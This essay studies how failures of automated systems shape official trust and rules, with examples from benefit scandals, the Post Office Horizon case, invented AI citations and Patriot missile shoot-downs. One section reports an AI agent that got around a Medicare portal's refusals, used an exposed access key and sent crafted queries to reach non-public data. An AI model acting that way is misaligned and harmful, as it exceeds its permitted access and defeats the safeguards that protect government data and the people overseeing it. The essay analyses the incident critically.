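# How AI failures and attacks shape official trust in machines, and whether their lessons generalise

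## What it means for an institution to trust a machine

Governments use automated systems to check benefit claims, sort tax returns and steer weapons, and some are preparing to let AI systems do office work on their own. Now and then one of these systems fails badly: it accuses innocent people, causes an accident, or is turned by an outsider against the people it serves. Officials then investigate, name a cause and write new rules, which may cover many systems that had no part in the failure. Research on this process draws on the psychology of trust in machines and on studies of how organisations learn. Much of it concerns whether a lesson from one machine holds for another.

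Suppose a welfare agency's fraud-detection software wrongly accuses several thousand people of cheating, and the agency switches it off. A licensing office in another ministry uses a different supplier's software to flag incomplete application forms. The head of that office sees the news and has to decide by Monday whether to leave her software running, have a clerk check every decision, or turn it off. The other agency's failure is some evidence about her own system, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the two systems have in common, which she may not know.

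### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for describing trust in machines comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act.

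Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, describing trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that whether people use a machine also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence, and that a definition of trust that includes intention or action mixes trust with these other factors. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, while a clerk who thinks the software is bad may use it because her manager insists. For an official, then, trust is an expectation that a particular system will do a particular task acceptably under particular conditions. Two officials can share that expectation but differ in whether they rely on the system, because one has more to lose from a mistake.

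Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when it exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. Nobody observes capability directly, so an office has to go by demonstrated reliability, meaning how often a stated version of the system has succeeded at a stated task under stated conditions. In Lee and See's terms, a person whose trust has high functional specificity decides separately how far to trust each of the machine's functions, rather than holding one opinion of the whole. Trust can also be specific in time, changing as the machine's capability changes, for example after a software update.

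Specificity matters because a system can be more accurate than people at one task and less accurate at another. Suppose an office uses one system both to read dates off scanned forms and to judge whether medical certificates support claims. The system is right 95% of the time on dates and 70% of the time on certificates. Clerks working alone are right 85% of the time on either task. With a thousand cases of each, the office makes the fewest errors, 200 in total, by giving the dates to the system and the certificates to the clerks.

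An office with a single level of trust can't get there, because it either hands over both tasks or keeps both. If it formed its opinion on the dates, it hands over both and makes 350 errors, having accepted 300 wrong judgements on certificates where the clerks would have made 150. If it formed its opinion on the certificates, perhaps after a scandal about them, it keeps both and makes 300 errors, with 100 more misread dates than the software would have produced. The average score, 82.5%, is no help. It is true of neither task, and it sits just below the clerks' 85%, so an office that goes by it gives up the software's good work on dates. (All this counts every error as equally bad. A wrong judgement on a certificate is probably worse than a wrong date, which makes the first mistake dearer still.)

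Some evidence suggests that people do let one opinion spread in this way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They scripted the AI's answers to hold its accuracy fixed within each task. Participants whose estimate of that accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They treat a fresh start on each task as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task may well be informative about its performance on another, and carrying over a third of the difference could be about right for someone who knows nothing else. The participants weren't officials, but the result casts doubt on any assumption that users will judge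 a system separately on each task without being prompted.

### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to decide on its answer alone. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a machine that could help. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

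Disuse often begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to a failure to consider how rare the condition is. If one benefit claim in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that catches 99% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims will flag 99 frauds and 999 honest claims out of 100,000. About ten in eleven of its alarms are false even though it is 99% accurate, and staff who see that for a month will start ignoring the real ones too. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can push those people into misuse or disuse, so the clerk who ignores the alarms may not be to blame.

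Two opposite habits of mind can lead to these errors. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, and it appears especially after people have seen the algorithm err. Biswas and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, note that a few visible mistakes can lower trust by more than the evidence warrants. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A clerk shows this bias if she has the applicant's payslip in front of her, sees that the software has the wrong income, and sends out the demand anyway.

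Disuse can also endanger people. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI, cites an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and unmanned vehicles behind it would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. If such a convoy works, an army that rejects it out of distrust puts more soldiers at risk than necessary. But Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that machine-learning systems were largely not ready for operations, so much of the distrust at the time may have been well calibrated.

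### Trust in the form of rules

An institution's trust in a machine is mostly set down in its rules and contracts, whereas a person's trust shifts a little with each thing she sees. Permissions set out what a system may do, procurement terms set out what a supplier must show before a sale, and mandatory reviews determine which outputs a person has to check. Legal presumptions set what a court must assume about a machine's records until someone proves otherwise, and bans prohibit a system's use. These documents are a better guide to how far a ministry trusts a system than what its minister says.

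The US State Department was drawing up such permissions in April 2026. FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reported a talk on AI agents by Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer. Agents use software tools to take a series of actions, whereas chatbots only answer questions. The department was considering them for jobs such as relocating diplomats and their families, which involves dozens of separate computer systems. Ritualo said that the department would follow the requirements of the White House budget office and the federal standards institute and add its own guardrails, that employees would be responsible for the outcomes, and that agents would make no foreign policy decisions. This is functional specificity in an institutional form, because the department would allow agents to help with relocations but not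 to decide foreign policy.

Ritualo also said that the department's chatbot, with roughly 58,000 users, had built trust among the staff for the next step, agents. That trust could plausibly make staff more willing to accept agents, but the chatbot's record would be weak evidence about the agents themselves, because it covers answering questions but not taking actions.

Rules last longer than opinions. Levitt and March (1988), in a review of research on organisational learning, describe organisations as turning inferences from history into routines, which they define broadly to include forms, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines can survive considerable staff turnover, which is often useful. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about the individual engineer, and a good approval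 process could do the same for software. But a routine can also keep a judgement in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. An office may still ban a product because of a version the supplier withdrew years ago, or still accept one because an earlier version did well, and the people who knew the reason may have retired.

Levitt and March add that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. This is bad for calibration, because an office with a target of 90% will tend to class a system that scores 89% as a failure, along with one that scores 60%.

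### From incident to rule

An incident leads to an inquiry, the inquiry to a stated cause, and the cause to a rule, which then affects the other systems it covers. Any of these steps can go wrong, and an Australian case that is still open shows several ways this can happen. On 18 June 2026, an agent run by the American company OpenAI was researching public spending on medicines and requested data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the agent got around the refusals and reached non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no sign that its agent had opened patient records.

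Officials can learn only from incidents that somebody notices. The Australian government learned of the breach of its health portal from OpenAI on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The failures officials learn from are therefore a skewed sample that overrepresents dramatic failures and those that companies choose to disclose. Officials also hear little about ordinary successes, and without those nobody can calculate a failure rate.

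An inquiry may settle on its facts too early. Albanese at first named three other Australian sites that the agents might have touched, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said those contacts appeared entirely normal. A rule written in the first week would have relied on that account, but OpenAI's later statements were more worrying. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that agents had also found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and taken configuration data and summary survey figures, and that a model had sent crafted queries to a New South Wales fire-history service to infer details not meant for the public.

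Then someone has to identify the cause, and usually there are several true ones. Albanese stressed that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which suggests controls on agents. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the data to move from the old portal to a better-protected platform, which treats the portal as the weak point. Albanese also complained that OpenAI was slow to give notice, which a duty to report would address. Each remedy could be right, but they apply to different systems, and an official who hears only one of the causes will inspect the wrong thing. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for what happens when an organisation connects an outcome with the wrong action, according to *Organizational learning*, AcaWiki's summary of their article.

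Institutions lose detail when they encode experience in routines, which AcaWiki's summary calls a lossy process. For example, "An experimental agent, looking for statistics, got past the refusals of a dated portal" could become "AI agents are a security risk", and a year later the manual might contain only the second sentence.

In the last step, the rule is applied to systems that nobody investigated. It can be too broad and stop a form-reading program that shares only the label "AI" with the failed system. It can also be too narrow and miss a program that has a different name and purpose but runs on the same faulty component. The head of the licensing office could therefore have harmless software banned or defective software approved.

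### Four kinds of event

How far an incident's lessons apply to other systems also depends on the kind of incident. The simplest kind is error. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Konaev and colleagues recount that investigators found the driving system recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking their bikes or crossing where they shouldn't. These findings are evidence about one task under one set of conditions, and also about a way of testing that left those conditions out, which other developers may use too.

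Sometimes the people who rely on the machine are at fault. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The lessons from such cases are partly about training, workload and displays, and they can apply to a very different machine if its crew is in a similar position. Staff misuse and machine error often occur together, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and an inquiry that stops at the first one it finds will miss the other.

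Attack by an outsider is a different problem, because an accuracy figure is an average over ordinary cases and an attacker looks for the cases that the system gets wrong. A system with an excellent record in peaceful use may never have been tested against someone trying to fool it. In an example given by Konaev and colleagues, an algorithm mistook a picture of a turtle for a gun after pixel changes invisible to the human eye.

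Finally, a system may act beyond its authority, as the Medicare agent did. Such a system may still be good at its task. Lee and See separate three grounds for trusting a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning whether it operates within its designers' intent. A wrong answer weakens trust in performance, but when an agent tries to get around a refusal, it weakens trust in process and purpose, and higher accuracy does little to repair that. Lee and See cite research on organisations which found that efforts to prove reliability failed to restore trust when people were worried about values.

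The Medicare breach falls under two of these headings, depending on an official's job. An official who plans to use agents would see a system that exceeded its authority, while one who maintains an old web portal would see a break-in by an outsider and care little that the outsider was software. The two could learn almost entirely different lessons from the breach.

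## Failures of government systems and the rules that followed

The investigation of the Medicare breach is still open, but courts and commissions have already dealt with several older failures, and those can be traced from the incident to a rule. How widely the rule applied depended a good deal on who made it. A judge decides a single case, which usually concerns one system, whereas a commission of inquiry can recommend changes to everything a government automates.

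### Benefits and fraud detection

In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health scheme for people on low incomes. Nurses instead asked each person a long list of questions, and software used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Other people gained hours. In later lawsuits, the state admitted that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that gave hundreds of people the wrong hours.

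The courts instead decided the matter on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method. State law requires an agency to announce a new rule and take comments on it, and the public notice had not made clear that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. In May 2018, a trial judge struck the rule down for lack of proper notice. That ruling applied to one system and left Arkansas free to readopt the formula after a proper consultation, but the state chose a different assessment, which it introduced in 2019.

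Michigan went further and let software make findings of fraud. In October 2013, its unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically treat the case as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

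The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Of 40,195 findings that no employee had looked at, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were mistaken, all made in under two years. In an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings, 93% were wrong, which is the figure most people quote. These percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all the claims that MiDAS handled. A system can process most claims correctly and still be wrong in most of its accusations, for the reason Parasuraman and Riley gave about alarms for rare events.

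Employees seem to have helped, since findings were wrong about half as often when one took part. But those may have been different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. These figures don't settle whether such checks work in general.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to go on suing agency officials for taking their money without adequate notice or a hearing. The case also brought out a flaw in the arithmetic. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, so that someone who had worked for only part of a quarter seemed to have hidden income in the rest. Michigan's legislature had already amended the unemployment law before the 2019 ruling. The agency can no longer find fraud from a computer-identified discrepancy alone, and an employee has to examine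 the facts first. This rule covers a class of decisions by one agency, whatever software it buys next. (Both the Arkansas and the Michigan stories have since served as material in experiments on trust.)

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake about averages on a far larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the yearly income in tax records with the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, it divided the yearly income by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. The scheme used data matching, division and automatic letters, but no machine learning.

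Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, is unemployed for the other 13, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 and is told to repay benefits she was entitled to. The average is right for someone who earns a steady wage all year. The method was therefore least accurate for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

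In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they owed nothing.

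The commission's recommendations went beyond debts. It proposed a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals, some only in principle, in November 2023. They cover everything the government automates, although the scheme that prompted them did little more than divide by 26. This broad scope is defensible because a person with a wrong debt needs an explanation and an appeal however simple the software was.

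The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit, and for years it demanded that parents who had made small mistakes repay a whole year's benefit. A family that could not prove it had paid a few hundred euros of its own share of the costs might owe tens of thousands. The first estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000 as victims.

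From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help pick applications for manual review. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. But the ruinous demands for full repayment came from the way officials read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld their reading until October 2019. In one of the best-known groups of cases, a fraud team of civil servants stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without needing a model.

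The Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. Parliament softened the repayment rules by requiring officials to consider whether a demand is proportionate. That reform did not concern machines, but in December 2022 the government opened a public register of algorithms, meant for public bodies generally.

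People often confuse this scandal with the court case over SyRI (System Risk Indication), a different system that linked personal data from many agencies to flag people at higher risk of committing fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because there was too little transparency for anyone to verify how the system worked. The court did not find that SyRI had falsely accused anyone, so officials should not cite the case as evidence that fraud models ruin innocent families. It also accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. The ruling applied only to SyRI's legal basis, but any ministry planning to link data on that scale has to take the court's reasoning into account.

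### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the benefit cases, officials trusted software that their own agencies ran, but in the British Post Office case the courts trusted the software too, because the law required them to. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, prosecutors wrongly took around 1,000 people to court, and some went to prison, lost everything they had or killed themselves. Many others used their savings to cover shortfalls that did not exist. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office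 scandals*.

The rules on computer evidence had once been much stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since applied a rebuttable presumption that a computer was operating correctly. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it must prove that it worked.

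The Post Office had wanted this change. In its response to the Law Commission's 1995 consultation, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, it called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Before Horizon, an average of six subpostmasters (who run the branches) or staff were convicted each year. Computer Weekly reports a later increase of 766%, which works out at about 52 a year. The new presumption and the new software were introduced at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise came from each.

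Subpostmasters found it nearly impossible to rebut the presumption. They could see that their accounts didn't balance, but not whether a software defect was the cause, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of defects. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* describes the hurdle as usually insurmountable and gives the trial of Seema Misra as an example. Lee Castleton tried to challenge the Post Office in a civil case and ended up bankrupt.

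The presumption also has a statistical problem, which would remain even if everyone were honest. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software gets 99.9% of the balances right. Most people would call that reliable. It would still get 520 balances wrong a year, and if half of those showed too little money, there would be 260 apparent thefts. If subpostmasters really stole on 50 occasions a year, about five in six of the shortfalls would be false. The computer nearly always works, as the law presumes, but prosecutors bring cases about the unusual weeks, when a fault is far more likely.

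More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in its Horizon software could have caused the apparent shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In Lee and See's terms this was overtrust, but that term understates the fault of some people inside the Post Office, who had reason to know better.

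Section 69 might not have prevented the wrongful convictions. It would have forced the Post Office to put forward evidence that Horizon worked, which would have given the defence a witness to question. But Computer Weekly also describes employees who signed false statements of truth, and an organisation willing to do that might have certified Horizon as well. The presumption made wrongful convictions easier, which is reason enough to change it, but it probably wasn't enough to cause them on its own.

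In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Computer Weekly quoted the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warning against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output. It wanted to leave out evidence that a device merely records, including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and data extracted from phones. The exclusion is meant to avoid delaying everyday prosecutions, but the boundary is unclear because a breathalyser also calculates its reading from a sensor.

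The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that peers were still asking what had come of it nearly a year later. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear and the government had had enough time.

Peers who wanted reform had first proposed restoring section 69. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved a milder amendment, the text of which is on Parallel Parliament. It would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Ministers preferred to work through the rules of court procedure, and she withdrew the amendment.

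The main objection to abolition is that almost every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, so a duty to prove that each computer worked could bring prosecutions to a halt. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, noted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* that ministers had used this argument to resist earlier proposals. She argued that the more cases depend on computers, the less acceptable it is to leave the computers unexamined. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the government's own comparisons with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing of systems, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication, yet their courts still function. These comparisons show that stricter rules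 are possible, but not how much of a burden they would be in England, where trials run differently.

The objection is strongest against section 69, which applied to every computer document, disputed or not. It is much weaker against the amendment of March 2026, under which courts would have admitted unchallenged evidence as before. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron raised a harder problem with that amendment in the debate, which is how a person can challenge a system she has no access to. A subpostmaster without the error logs could have done little with a right to dispute Horizon's figures.

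The judges and lawyers who write the procedural rules have moved cautiously. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) note the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. One of those conditions is in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which requires proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate. That could catch a typing error, but it would probably do little about software that produces the wrong total from the right figures, which was the problem with Horizon.

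Even the modest draft has not yet become law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the part on hearsay, where the draft would go. As of October 2026, the presumption therefore still stands in England and Wales, nearly seven years after the High Court's judgment on Horizon.

The lesson has also been applied to older Post Office software. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that an earlier program, Capture, had been wrong too, and that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. Some branches used Capture between 1992 and 2000, and Lloyd reports that the consultants Kroll found it likely to be faulty. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation of the software that the Post Office used before Horizon. Capture ran on individual machines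 from floppy disks and Horizon ran on a network, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in the other. But in both cases the Post Office believed its computers over its subpostmasters, which is a good reason to examine its other systems.

LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports that the Post Office still runs versions of Fujitsu's Horizon software and has extended the contract to March 2027 while other firms prepare a replacement. Fujitsu has voluntarily paused bids for new public customers but can still compete for work from existing ones.

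The government still supports using computers in criminal justice after Horizon. In the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, ministers back AI tools to sort and summarise the material that police collect, which in an average fraud case means over four million documents. Sorting evidence is a different task from proving a theft, so the government can consistently use software for the first and distrust it for the second. But the Horizon prosecutions went wrong at disclosure, and if a tool overlooks a document that would help the defence, the defence may never learn that it exists.

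### Invented references in official documents

Text-generating AI systems sometimes produce references to nonexistent books and articles, called hallucinations. In 2026 some appeared in South Africa's draft national policy on AI, which the cabinet approved on 25 March and the government published for comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then found that several of the draft's academic citations were fictitious. At least six of the 67 sources were invented, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One that iAfrica cites. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy in late April. TechCentral (2026) reports that his department suspended two officials and that, in the same fortnight, the home affairs department suspended two more over invented references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration.

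Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he took the episode as proof of the need for "vigilant human oversight". The department's statement, which TimesLIVE quotes, also faulted the users, condemning the "irresponsible use of AI tools". Neither the minister nor the department proposed banning the tools. The immediate consequences were limited to one document and a few members of staff.

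In 2025 academics found invented references and quotations in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, about the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers. One false quotation was attributed to the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte blamed the tools, telling the government that "the use of the generative AI tools had resulted in inaccurate outputs". It corrected the report and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000. Canada went further after Deloitte gave Newfoundland and Labrador a 526-page healthcare report with false citations. The refund in Australia settled one contract, but iAfrica says that the Canadian government now requires all bidders to disclose every intended use of AI, including bidders that use it well.

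ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. Chiara Gallese, a law and data ethics researcher, blamed the lack of mandatory verification. When nonexistent studies appeared in the White House's 2025 report on children's health, its press secretary called the errors "formatting issues" and did not blame software or staff.

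The case for blaming the missing check is strong here because checking would have taken so little work. Anyone who had looked up ten of South Africa's 67 references at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones. Looking up ten footnotes in the ENISA report would have given about a 42% chance of finding a bad one, and checking all 492 would have taken only days. A nonexistent article is also an unusually easy error to recognise. An office that learns only to confirm that its references exist will still miss the subtler error of an AI tool misdescribing a real article.

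### Faulty machines or missing safeguards

One reading of these cases is that the machines were seldom the main problem, and that officials had failed to provide legal authority, notice, an appeal or a check. This roughly matches the causes that courts, inquiries and ministers named. Arkansas lost for failing to give proper notice, and Michigan's officials had to answer for taking money without a proper hearing. Averaging had no basis in Australian law, the SyRI legislation offered too little transparency, and Malatsi blamed a lack of verification.

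Horizon doesn't fit this pattern because the fault began in the software, which the High Court found could create false shortfalls. Poor disclosure and the legal presumption that computers work correctly explain why those shortfalls led to convictions. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits badly for a different reason. Parents could appeal, but this gave them little protection because judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority, and many parents lost.

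Even where the count holds, it partly reflects how lawsuits work. Lawyers choose arguments that can win, and it is easier to prove that an agency skipped a public notice than that a formula misjudges the needs of disabled people. A judge who can decide the case on the missing notice has little reason to examine the formula. In Arkansas, the cerebral palsy error was real, and it came out because litigation made the state explain its software. Robodebt's legal and technical faults were almost the same, since the debts were unlawful largely because a yearly average can't establish what a person earned in a given fortnight.

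A missing check also does harm only when there is an error it would have caught. Every case except SyRI combined bad output, a bad formula or a misreading of the law with some failure to stop it. Officials who hear only about the procedural failures may consult properly on a bad formula and then use it again. If they hear only about the software, they may buy a better program but keep sending its questionnaires to accounts that nobody opens.

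| Case | What the system did | People affected | Cause named | What followed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Sorted disabled people into groups with fixed hours | Hundreds through one coding error; others through cuts | No proper public notice of the new method | Court struck down the rule | One system |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Made automatic findings of fraud | About 44,000 wrong findings, some with staff involved | No adequate notice or hearing | An employee must examine the facts | A class: one agency's fraud findings |
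| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged yearly income over fortnights | About 433,000 | No legal authority; burden of proof on recipients | Proposed legal framework and audit body | All automation in government services |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Picked applications for officials to check | Well over 30,000 parents | Harsh repayment law, discrimination, weak protection by courts | Softer repayment rules; algorithm register | Benefit law; public-sector algorithms as a class |
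| SyRI, Netherlands | Linked data to flag fraud risks | No finding of false accusations | Too little transparency in the legislation | Court held the legislation unlawful | One system |
| Horizon, UK | Showed false shortfalls in branch accounts | Around 1,000 wrongly prosecuted; over 14,000 paid | Software errors; failures of investigation and disclosure | Convictions quashed; presumption still in force | Redress for one system; proposed reform for software-generated evidence |
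| South African AI policy | Invented references | No individuals identified | Missing verification | Policy withdrawn; officials suspended | One document and its staff |
| Deloitte report, Australia | Invented references and quotations | No individuals identified | Inaccurate output from AI tools, according to Deloitte | Correction and partial refund | One contract |
| ENISA reports, EU | Invented sources | No individuals identified | No mandatory verification, according to a critic | Agency admitted the errors | Two reports |

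## Military accidents and the disputes over what they showed

Investigators of military accidents also disagree about whether to blame the machine or the people and rules around it, and, as with the Medicare breach, the lesson depends on which of several causes they pick. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, misread correct tracking data from their computers and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 the computers of the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles, and the soldiers in charge trusted the identification. An officer who knows only about the *Vincennes* may decide that crews should trust such systems more, while one who knows only about Patriot may decide that they should trust them less.

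### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that when the Army first fielded the system in 1984, Army guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

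In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to handle each step of the defence. The Army came away very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft and a dispute among scientists over how many Scuds it had stopped. The Army kept using automatic mode, staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Hawley had urged caution in a 1992 paper, without success. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been weak evidence about how the system would treat a friendly jet.

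Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

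The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit, and the soldiers could not see that it had. Their equipment lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system.

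Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) recounts the incident in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

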